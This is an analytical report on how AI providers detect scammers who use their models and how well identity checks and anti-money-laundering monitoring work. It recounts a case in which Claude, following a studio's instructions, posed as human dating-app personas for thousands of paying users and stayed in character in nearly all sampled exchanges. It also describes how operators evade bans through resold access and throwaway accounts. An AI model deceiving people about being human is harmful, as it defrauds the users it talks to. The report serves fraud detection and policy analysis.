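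OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes scammers who offered people high pay for trivial online tasks and then charged them to unlock their earnings. Their accounts alternated between translating incoming messages into Chinese and translating replies from Chinese, in languages ranging from German to Kinyarwanda. The same supposed employers appeared in many separate conversations, and public reports had already identified two of them as alleged scams. The offers were also implausible. One promised more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when a thousand likes sold for less than $10.

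In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a scam center in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory beds. Some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. A Cambodian group filled a WhatsApp investment chat with an "expert" and several supposed investors, and translated their whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. The provider could see one user writing all the parts in what looked to a victim like a group of keen traders.

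Account history also helps separate scammers from the people they write to. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. A scam message in a chat may therefore mean that a worried recipient pasted it in. The recipient usually asks whether the message is genuine, whereas a scammer returns with the victim's answer and asks what to say next.

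### Cases from other companies

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an operation in which even whole conversations revealed very little. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and about 2.36 million messages. Users paid for messages and matches with in-app coins. The studio also hired real people for live video calls to convince users that the other profiles were real.

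The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They told each persona never to admit it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Anthropic concluded that the deception and the way the apps made money "were not visible from inside any exchange". An honest companion app could produce the same conversations, since the fraud lay in what the studio told its users.

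Developer documents also described a component that ran only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio had bought access through resellers and spread its use across many throwaway organizations. Anthropic notes that its general checks for account abuse often shut down such accounts. A provider can therefore stop a scam because of how its accounts were opened, even if it doesn't recognize the scam.

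An earlier case shows how ordinary a single request can be. Anthropic (2025) reported on a Telegram bot that used AI models to help romance scammers write messages and had more than 10,000 monthly users. One user uploaded a photo of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him.

Google and Microsoft have published less about fraud by users of their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mainly covers hackers and state-backed groups. It reports that their most common use of language models "mirrors that of standard users", who use them for research and troubleshooting. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes police impersonators who register Google accounts in bulk, but does not connect them to its Gemini models. Microsoft's *AI-powered deception* covers fraud against the company's services in general. Microsoft reported blocking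 about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour, according to AI News (2025), but this figure does not show how many scammers use its AI products.

### Adding up weak signals

The table lists the main behavioral signals in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Neither company says how often honest accounts show the same behavior, so the last column is an informed guess.

| Behavior | Where it appeared | Honest users who might do the same |
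|---|---|---|
| Translating both sides of live chats | Romance-baiting, Wrong Number, False Witness | Interpreters, exporters, couples without a shared language |
| Long biographies of invented people | Romance-baiting, Cambodian investment scam | Novelists, game developers |
| Several unrelated identities | Poipet | Ghostwriters, marketing agencies |
| Chats that move from romance to investment | Romance-baiting, Poipet | Fraud trainers, victims asking for advice |
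| Daily lists of people with expected payments | Date Bait | Sales teams, fundraisers |
| Records of staff debts, fines or dormitory beds | Poipet, Myanmar | Employers who house migrant workers |
| Forged credentials | False Witness, Poipet | Film-makers, fraud trainers |
| Fleets of throwaway accounts | Anthropic's dating-app case | Software testers |

Most of these signals are weak on their own, but a provider can combine them. If the pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihood ratios:

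posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose one account in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a certain kind of message is 1.5 times as common among fraudsters as among honest users. One such message raises the probability of fraud from 0.01% to 0.015%, which is too small a change to be useful. But twenty independent messages of this kind multiply the odds of fraud by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. That raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:3, a probability of 25%. After thirty messages, the probability is about 95%.

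The main argument for account-level monitoring is that it lets a provider add up the small amount of evidence in each message, which the provider would lose by judging each one separately. The provider could then, in principle, identify a scammer who never sends an obviously fraudulent request.

### Why the evidence adds up more slowly in practice

The calculation counts only the suspicious messages, but the others are evidence too. Suppose the ratio of 1.5 comes from requests for a warmer tone, which make up 30% of fraudsters' messages and 20% of honest users' messages. A message without such a request then has a likelihood ratio of 70/80, or 0.875, which is slight evidence of honesty. A typical honest user who sends 100 messages will ask for a warmer tone in 20 of them. A system that counted only those 20 would put the probability of fraud at 25%. Counting all 100 gives a combined ratio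 of 1.5²⁰ × 0.875⁸⁰, or about 0.08, so the account is about thirteen times less likely to be fraudulent than it was before any messages were counted. A system that adds up warning signs and ignores evidence of honesty will end up flagging its heaviest users.

Messages from the same account are also not independent. Someone who translates between Chinese and Indonesian today will probably do so tomorrow, because it is their job or their family's language. The twentieth translation then adds almost nothing to the first. Statisticians have a rough correction for this, in which n related observations count as only

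n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty messages count as about four. The combined ratio falls from 3,325 to about 5.4, and the probability of fraud from 25% to about 0.05%. Collecting more messages barely helps, because even an unlimited number would count as only five, with a combined ratio of about 7.6.

Honest users whose jobs produce the same signals as fraud also limit detection. An honest sales team contacts strangers all day, a translator handles both sides of other people's conversations, and a dating coach writes affectionate messages for many clients. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to fraudsters and 2,000 belong to honest people whose work produces the same weak signals just as often. With enough messages, the provider might separate these 2,100 accounts from the rest, but only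 4.8% of them would be fraudulent. More evidence of the same kind could never raise that share, because the ratio of 1.5 was an average over all honest users, and for these 2,000 it is 1.

To separate the scammers from these honest users, the provider needs a signal that the honest users rarely produce. Within the group of 2,100, the odds of fraud are 1 to 20. If lists of "kill" values were 200 times as common among the scammers as among the others, finding one would raise the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Weak signals are therefore most useful for choosing which accounts to examine. A decision to ban someone should rest on something more specific, such as a forged bar card, or on a fact an investigator can check elsewhere, such as whether the law firm exists.

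### Following an operation across accounts

In "False Witness", only some of the accounts made forged documents. An account that only translated might have looked innocent if OpenAI had examined it alone. Once investigators connect it to an account that forged a bar card, the forgery becomes evidence about both. Connecting accounts is also the main way to deal with new ones, which have no history. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who register accounts automatically and keep replacing them, so a provider may never see many messages from any one account.

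The process usually combines automated searching with human investigation. In March 2025, Anthropic described analyzing large volumes of conversations for patterns of misuse, with methods meant to protect privacy, and using classifiers to check individual requests and responses. Together, these led its staff to accounts that they investigated and banned. Research such as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also finds defenses that remember a user's past requests promising, but has not yet shown this for fraud.

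When investigators find one suspicious account, they look for others that share something with it. In "Wrong Number", the recurring company names linked separate conversations. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese surveillance case in which the company found a second group of accounts because they used the same technical infrastructure as the first. Providers also keep what they learn for later cases. After an employment scam in which people used Claude to get and keep jobs, Anthropic (2025) improved its tools for "collecting, storing, and correlating" known indicators of the scheme.

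Shared infrastructure can also make unrelated people look connected. While investigating biological research, Anthropic found that what looked like one user was a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and found that some of those accounts carried requests from two other companies. The dating-app studio also bought its access through resellers. If a provider treats everyone behind a reseller as one operation, it can wrongly count evidence of one customer's scam against the others.

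Published measurements of how well this works are scarce. Anthropic attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to Alibaba, which shows that a provider can connect accounts on a large scale. It also reports that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after the ban. We can't tell from either fact how many accounts Anthropic missed or wrongly included. Anthropic came a little closer to measuring this when it searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search was not about fraud, but it shows that a provider can get many harmless results when it selects accounts by who is behind them.

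In October 2025, OpenAI reported that scam centers very often change some of their behavior and try again after being banned. One Cambodian group had ChatGPT write messages telling its victims that its WhatsApp groups had been banned because a competitor falsely reported them. A provider that relies on the signals from its last investigation may therefore find fewer of them in the next one.

### How far the published cases can be trusted

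The published cases include only operations that were caught, some of them partly by luck. The "Wrong Number" scammers texted apparently random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found.

This selection can make a signal seem much more useful than it is. Suppose 1,000 scam operations use a provider's models, and 100 of them keep incriminating records in their chats. The provider catches 80 of those 100, but only 18 of the other 900. Of the 98 operations it can write about, 82% kept such records, although only 10% of all the operations did. Anyone who estimated likelihood ratios from the reports would get a ratio for such records about eight times too high. They would also be too quick to trust an account without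 them, even though 90% of the operations keep none.

A gang that did its bookkeeping in a spreadsheet and used a chatbot only for translation would leave little of the kind of evidence that exposed "Date Bait" and the Poipet network. The published cases cannot show how many gangs already work this way.

The losses in these reports are uncertain too. OpenAI says that the "Date Bait" scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but its main source is what the scammers typed, and workers may exaggerate to please a supervisor. In the romance-baiting case, OpenAI could not see whether any targets paid, and some recognized the scam or told the scammer to leave them alone. The evidence of losses is somewhat better in "Wrong Number", because some of the supposed employees demanded refunds, which suggests that they had paid.

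No provider publishes its recall, the share of fraud on its service that it detects. US senators Hassan and Hawley (2025) wrote to AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, asking for annual figures on detected scam violations, human reviews and suspended accounts. They also asked how the companies distinguish a business's mass promotional emails from malicious ones. The annual figures would show how much fraud the companies find, but calculating recall also requires an estimate of how much they miss.

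To estimate what share of fraudulent accounts it detects, a provider could investigate a random sample of its accounts. This would take a lot of work, because if one account in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 50,000 would contain only about five fraudulent accounts. An easier method would be to take scam accounts that police or messaging companies had found independently and check how many the provider had already flagged. However, this estimate would cover only operations that somebody had caught.

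## Does verifying identity keep fraudsters out?

Identity verification doesn't keep fraudsters out on its own. A genuine passport shows who someone is but not what they plan to do, so a provider can't use it to tell which customers are scammers. Verification may still deter some scammers and may stop a banned one from coming back under a new email address. How well it does so depends on how easily scammers can use someone else's identity or switch to another model, and on how carefully companies carry out the checks.

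### Identity and intent

The shopkeeper who forwarded a scam group's money had passed his bank's identity check with his own driver's license. Banks call someone who moves criminal money through an account in their own name a money mule. The bank had identified him correctly, but the people running the scam were not its customers.

If scammers and honest customers are equally likely to hold a valid document, passing an identity check has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Failing the check isn't strong evidence of fraud either. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists blurry photos, expired documents and technical faults among the reasons a check can fail.

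An identity check can still help identify fraudsters if they are less willing than legitimate users to complete it. Suppose the hypothetical provider with 100,000 accounts asks for ID from everyone its system flagged, 80 fraudsters and 999 legitimate users. If 90% of the legitimate users and 30% of the fraudsters complete the check (both rates are invented), about 100 legitimate users and 56 fraudsters drop out. Fraudsters then make up 36% of the dropouts, compared with 7.4% of everyone flagged. But the 24 fraudsters who passed now look safer, and about 100 legitimate users have lost their accounts because they had no suitable document or didn't want to hand it over. The gap in completion rates would also shrink if fraudsters found other people to take the check for them.

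### Experiments on company-formation firms and banks

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that are supposed to identify their customers do so. They started with firms that sell shell companies, which do no real business but can hold money and bank accounts. A criminal can use a shell company much like a money mule, to keep their own name off the account, so international standards call for the firms that sell them to identify each company's real owner.

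In 2010 and 2011, in an experiment called Global Shell Games, the researchers emailed 3,773 of these firms in more than 170 countries and territories. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers repeated the experiment with different firms in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the two rounds.

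| Response to the email | 2010–11 (7,146 emails) | 2020–21 (about 5,400 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer that required certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer that required only uncertified ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer that required no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of replies offered a company without any proof of identity. Another 26% accepted an uncertified copy of an ID, so 48% fell short of the full standard. US firms seldom answered, but 274 of their 660 replies offered an untraceable company. A customer would have had to email about 10 firms in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD to get such an offer, and more than 25 in offshore financial centers, despite their worse reputation. Firms responded similarly to customers with high-risk and low-risk profiles.

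Governments had tightened their laws considerably by then. Findley, Gullo and colleagues used a database of financial-secrecy rules in 61 countries and territories. Even the weakest of these places scored better in 2015 than most of the strongest had in 1990. In 2010, firms in places with stricter rules tended to behave better, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in behavior. Firms' behavior did not improve over the next decade. The average number of emails needed to get an untraceable company fell from 11 to 10. The researchers call this comparison tentative because the two rounds covered different firms.

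One reform of that decade was the public register of company owners. Owners declare themselves without having to provide proof, and the British register has an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, listed as living in "Heaven". If a model provider asks customers to state their intended use but never checks the answers, its information is equally unreliable.

*Banking bad?*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a later experiment that tested whether banks treat risky customers differently from safe ones. This time the researchers formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. They sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and received replies to 22.7%, according to an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021).

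Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk baseline. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh) or from tax havens (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles). The researchers also set up a trust in Pakistan to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. In some emails, they wrote that the owner insisted on keeping his identity secret.

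Banks replied somewhat less often to companies from outside Australia and New Zealand, but only the demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan clearly made them more likely to refuse an account. International rules call for extra checks on risky customers, but even in these two cases banks turned more of them away without checking the rest of them more closely. Whether a company reported $500,000 or $30 million in business made no significant difference. The 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected much larger differences.

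In the summary published with their data, Findley and colleagues describe the banks as "moderately responsive to risk" but call the effects small. They suggest that large organizations follow standard procedures, which leave little room for judging customers individually.

The emails show only the start of this process. A bank that names few documents in its reply may ask for more when the customer applies, or reject the application after seeing them. It can also monitor the account afterwards. It is also hard to tell why a bank didn't reply, but about 75% of those that didn't had also ignored a harmless test question, so most of them were probably not screening anyone out. Some replies were ambiguous. When a bank asked for "your" passport, it could have meant the passport of the research assistant who wrote the email or of the company's owner. The researchers followed up to find out, and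 counted a bank as breaking the rules if it still didn't ask for the owner's ID.

The experiments therefore measure whether firms ask for identification, and can't show how much crime a completed check prevents. A model provider should find asking easier, because its software can require a document from every customer it selects. Deciding whom to select is harder, and requires judgments about risk that the banks rarely made. The US results are also relevant because the US did not regulate company-formation firms during the first round. Model providers likewise verify customers mostly by choice, so a published policy doesn't guarantee consistent checks.

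### Identity checks at AI companies in late 2026

Anthropic began checking the IDs and selfies of some Claude users in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. An outside company, Persona, collects the images and runs the check. By late August, Anthropic had added a check for businesses, which must give their legal name, address and registration number.

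Anthropic says on its help page that it may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. SC Media reported that in June a company spokesperson described the checks more narrowly, as a way for users with flagged accounts to appeal. Anthropic has not said what share of its users will have to verify their identity, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

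Some users have lost their accounts just after taking the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) covers complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber who lives in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed four reasons the company might ban an account after verification: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, opening the account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. An ID can help establish a user's location and age, but not an intention to defraud.

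In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations that use its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that passing the check gave access to advanced models, and that one person's ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. By August 2026, OpenAI had tightened the limit to one account or organization per person. Under its *API Organization Verification*, the company may block people who try to verify several. It may also ask businesses about their intended use and compare their details with official records. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. OpenAI occasionally asks other users for a government ID too, according to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

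The strictest checks are for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The company's Trusted Access for Cyber program, now called Daybreak, gives approved users models that refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was limiting its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organizations.

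Individuals who apply to OpenAI's program go through a government ID check and KYC screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to protect the account. OpenAI reserves the higher of its two tiers for approved organizations and bars customers from reselling their access. By November 2026, OpenAI had removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification system and told them to reapply.

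An ordinary account is enough for a scammer who wants a warmer message in Indonesian. A similar program might do more for honest users whose work resembles fraud. A fraud-awareness trainer could verify her employer once and then get fewer refusals when she asks for realistic phishing examples. Filters would then hinder people like her less, but they would be no better at stopping scammers.

### Borrowed identities and resold access

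A scam group can pass an identity check with somebody else's documents. Some people lend or sell their identities, and others may not know that a criminal is using theirs. Banks face the same problem with shell companies. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, by Findley and colleagues, points out that a bank has to establish who a person is and whether that person owns the company or is standing in for someone else. A provider that checks a user's passport establishes who the person is, but not whether they are acting for someone else.

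Scam compounds also have many real people who could pass identity checks. A division of 300 workers, like the one in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues described, could in principle open 300 verified accounts under a limit of one per person. The provider might then have the names of trafficked workers on file, but not those of the managers who profit from the scam.

Resellers create another gap, because the provider may know who the reseller is but not who its customers are. This trade can become large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

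The AI companies reached Claude through services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban could shut the network down.

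AI companies can afford more accounts than most scam groups, but the studio behind the fake dating apps also bought its access from resellers. The report shows how easily customers could replace banned accounts under the weaker checks of the time. It doesn't show that identity checks fail, because Anthropic published the report two months before it began asking Claude users for ID.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups. It said people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Trusted-access programs run the same risk, because fraudsters have a reason to pose as researchers if verified researchers get better terms than everyone else.

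### Evidence that checks raise costs

An identity check can be useful even if some scammers get past it. Raising the cost of each new account may be enough to make some scams unprofitable.

Some of the best evidence comes from advertising. Regulators have pressed Meta to verify every advertiser's identity before accepting ads, according to a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025). In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the countries where the company required it, according to a passage quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025). Taiwanese officials told Reuters that scam ads fell significantly after Taiwan made verification mandatory, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

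Much of the gain in those countries came at other countries' expense. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to users elsewhere. According to one of the documents, the harm would move to other countries along with the revenue. Meta estimated that checking all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. A scammer who faced a model provider's ID check in one country could try to register in another, though the provider would not reroute the scam automatically as Meta's system did.

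The market for fake accounts gives a more direct measure of cost. Many websites ask new users to confirm a phone number, and sellers will pass this check for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks those fees on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Euronews (2025) reported that they believe SIM regulation and ID checks would make fake accounts more expensive to produce.

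Even the Japanese price is small compared with what a successful scam can earn. A group that replaced 100 accounts a month would pay less than $500 for the phone checks, while OpenAI estimated that the "Date Bait" scammers might be taking thousands of dollars a day. A passport and selfie should cost more to obtain than a phone number, but the index doesn't measure how much more.

Some fake activity also gets past strong checks at sign-up. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* describes a test in which people bought fake activity on several social networks. The Russian network VKontakte had the strongest barriers to new accounts, including identity verification linked to the government. The testers could still buy fake activity there, and 70% of it remained after four weeks.

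How much a check costs scammers depends on how quickly the provider bans them, since they need a new identity only after a ban:

cost per day of use = price of a new account ÷ days until the ban

Suppose a new account costs a scammer $0.30 without an ID check and $30 with one.

| Time until the ban | Cost per day without an ID check | Cost per day with an ID check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $0.005 | $0.50 |
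| 2 days | $0.15 | $15 |

For a group that uses 50 accounts, the ID check adds about $25 a day in costs if bans take two months, and about $740 a day if they take two days. These prices are invented, but the check adds more when bans are faster, whatever the prices are. It does little to a scammer whom the provider never detects. Quick bans also have little effect if the scammer can replace an account for a few cents.

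### Making a ban last

The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI had banned the first. If OpenAI had required ID for both, it could have matched the names when the shooter signed up again. Email addresses are much less useful for matching accounts, because anyone can create a new one in minutes.

A provider can make this comparison only if the returning user has to show ID. Under OpenAI's rules for organizations, a user may have to verify their identity again to get an advanced model, but can usually open a new account for ordinary translation without doing so. A scammer banned by OpenAI could therefore lose access to the features that require verification and still have the tools needed for a romance scam.

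If a provider checks ID only on flagged accounts, a banned scammer can open a new account and use it until the system flags it. The scammer must then show the same document as before, find another person's, or give up the account. If the scammer shows the same document, staff can close the account without proving the fraud again, which can make the investigation much shorter.

To keep banned users out from the start, the provider would have to check everyone at sign-up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2025 that about 800 million people used its systems, so the company would need to collect and protect hundreds of millions of identity documents to exclude a small number of scammers. The requirement would also exclude honest people who have no accepted ID. Permanently linking bans to identity would make mistakes more serious too, because a wrongly banned user could no longer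 open a new account.

### Moving to open-weight models

Scammers can also avoid a provider's checks by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves, which leaves the provider no account to verify or ban. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models with their safeguards removed produced ready-to-use material far more often, but a scammer who wants only translation or a friendlier tone doesn't need the safeguards removed.

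The cost of switching to an open-weight model therefore limits how much a provider can achieve by making its accounts more expensive. If a group can run such a model for $200 a month, it has little reason to pay $700 a day for borrowed identities. But switching takes some technical work, and convenience seems to matter. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, even though they could have downloaded other models. Stricter checks might push some groups toward open-weight models and lead others to use AI less, but it is unclear how many would do either.

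A provider that drives a scam group away can no longer see what the group is doing. OpenAI could read the "kill" reports and the records of workers' debts because the groups kept them in ChatGPT. If those groups had moved to a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had fewer scammers on its service and nothing to pass on to the police, while the victims might have received the same messages.

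## How well has anti-money-laundering monitoring worked?

Nobody has a good measure of how much money laundering banks prevent. The best-known estimate is that authorities worldwide seize far less than 1% of criminal money, but it leaves out crimes that people abandon because they can't use the proceeds. Police use banks' reports, but mostly in cases they have already opened. Economists have warned for about twenty years that fines push banks to report too much.

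### Estimates of seized money

An interception rate compares the criminal money that authorities take with the amount that criminals make:

interception rate = criminal money seized ÷ total criminal proceeds

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that probably about 0.2% of the money laundered through the world's financial system was seized. It put the total laundered at about $1.6 trillion for 2009, which implies seizures of roughly $3 billion a year.

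Europol, the EU's police agency, estimates that authorities confiscate under 2% of criminal proceeds in the EU. Its survey for 2010 to 2014 compared countries' records of seized assets with an estimate of €110 billion a year in criminal proceeds. Authorities froze about 2.2% of this sum but eventually confiscated only 1.1%, because courts return some frozen money and some cases fail.

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is more pessimistic. Pol puts the effect on criminal finances below 0.1% and finds that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. If recoveries were $3 billion a year, for example, these ratios would correspond to slightly more than $3 trillion in criminal proceeds and $300 billion in compliance costs.

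The total for criminal proceeds is the least certain number in these calculations, because criminals don't report their proceeds. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites a consensus range for money laundering of 2% to 5% of global GDP. With seizures of $3 billion, this range would put the UN's rate between about 0.1% and 0.3%. The rate is uncertain but very low across the whole range. It also reflects more than bank monitoring, since police seize some money without a bank's help, such as cash found in a drug raid.

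The checks could have a large effect on crime even if authorities seize little money. A drug dealer who keeps his cash in a cellar because he is afraid of the bank loses much of the use of it, even if nobody seizes it. Other criminals pay professionals to launder their money, and Takáts cites estimates that the fee is 5% to 15%. On $1 million, that is $50,000 to $150,000, whereas a seizure rate of 0.2% costs criminals an average of $2,000. If bank checks are the main reason for the fees, they cost criminals much more through fees than through seizures. But nobody knows how much launderers would charge without the checks, and the fees go to other criminals.

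Pol's cost comparison has the same gap, because it counts only recovered money as a benefit and leaves out any crime the system prevents.

### Whether anyone can evaluate the system

Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday asked in 2018 whether anyone could evaluate the anti-money-laundering system without better data. They found that official evaluations had made little effort to measure whether the system achieves its goals.

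Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, adds that the policy's goals are unclear. Officials and prosecutors across the EU gave him many different answers when he asked what it was for, including reducing money laundering, fighting drug crime or tax evasion, and simply complying with international standards. The number of reports isn't much help in judging effectiveness either, because a rise may mean that there is more laundering or that banks have become better at noticing it, which could in turn drive launderers to other countries.

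Ferwerda tried to compare costs and benefits instead. He counted confiscated money, fines and reduced crime as benefits, and included lost privacy and the work of banks and police among the costs. No EU country had figures for everything, so he combined data from 27 of them to describe a hypothetical country of 10 million people. His best estimate for the cost of supervising banks and other firms there was €14.3 million a year, within a possible range of about €0.3 million to €112 million. He had to extrapolate the cost of police work from the Hungarian police. These gaps ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis, and they weaken claims that the system is a success as much as claims that it is a failure.

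Recovery rates are easier to calculate for fraud, because victims know what they lost. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers a program that works with foreign agencies to recover money from online fraud. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses through it that year. Partner agencies froze half of this money and returned about a quarter of the total to victims. The program handled only 392 cases, with an average loss of more than $900,000, so its results are weak evidence about smaller scams. Its investigators also started with a complaint about a particular payment, which banks looking for launderers and model providers looking for scammers usually lack.

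### What police do with banks' reports

*Getting to Effectiveness* is a survey of 19 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them. In 2017, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept records of police inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to an inquiry. If this rate held for all 19 banks, police would have followed up about one alert in 625.

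The banks' risk ratings were not very selective. They rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk, but a median of only about 6% of them were the subject of a suspicious activity report (SAR), and 0.3% of a police inquiry.

The banks want lighter rules, so they benefit from showing that most reports are useless. And a SAR without an inquiry isn't necessarily a false alarm. Police can read it in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the bank never learns that they used it. They may also believe a report but have nobody free to investigate. We therefore can't infer the precision of banks' monitoring from the 4%. We also don't know how many of the alerts that banks dismissed concerned real crimes, because nobody checked.

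Official figures suggest police use the reports much more than the survey implies. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, most of them through other agencies' own systems. That year, banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

A report's usefulness depends partly on whether it starts a case or helps with an open one. Teams of investigators in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to pick out reports worth pursuing, according to the IRS, the US tax agency. If one of these teams chose the bank's report on the shopkeeper, that report would start a case. But if the retired teacher went to the police first, a detective could search for the shopkeeper's name and find the report, which might identify ten other possible victims and the cryptocurrency exchange that received the money.

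Helping with an open case is much more common, at least at the IRS. The table combines figures from IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) and FinCEN's review. "Bank reports" here includes cash reports as well as SARs.

| Investigations in fiscal 2025 | Connection to bank reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by IRS criminal investigators | A report started the case | 11.7% |
| Opened by IRS criminal investigators | The main subject had at least one report | 88.6% |
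| FBI, organized crime and drugs | Some link to a report | 47.6% |
| FBI, complex financial crime | Some link to a report | 38.8% |
| FBI, transnational organized crime | Some link to a report | 32.8% |
| FBI, public corruption | Some link to a report | 27.4% |
| FBI, international terrorism | Some link to a report | 15.1% |

Suspicious activity reports started about nine in ten of the IRS cases that began with a report, or roughly 10% of all the cases IRS criminal investigators opened. FinCEN also says the FBI arrested 5,957 people in cases with some tie to bank reports, but it doesn't say how many of those cases began with a report or whether the reports made a difference.

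The 88.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of the IRS's subjects had a routine report of a large cash transaction, and an honest restaurant owner may have dozens of these. To tell whether a report is evidence of crime, we would need to know how many similar people not under investigation also had one, and neither agency publishes that number.

### The Cato Institute's criticism

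The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that these figures show the system doesn't work. The title of Anthony (2026), *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, compares all the reports filed in fiscal 2025 with an estimate of the IRS investigations they started. Anthony points out that the share of IRS cases that begin with a report has fallen four years in a row.

Anthony's comparison is too harsh. The 275 figure comes from an estimate of 2,631 IRS investigations and seems to count only cases started by SARs. Including those started by cash reports and similar filings would raise it to about 308. More importantly, 464 agencies can search FinCEN's data, and Anthony divides the reports sent to all of them by the cases that began at just one, the IRS. Comparing the 275 cases with the 4.8 million SARs alone would still give only one IRS case for about every 17,500 SARs, but nobody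 knows how many cases started at the other agencies.

Anthony is also skeptical of a FinCEN survey in which about 90% of users said the data were valuable. FinCEN itself warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. Anthony sees a direct conflict between the IRS's 11.7% and the 86% of users who said they had used the data to open a new investigation. But both figures can be true, because an investigator who has opened one case from a report and nine in other ways could answer yes.

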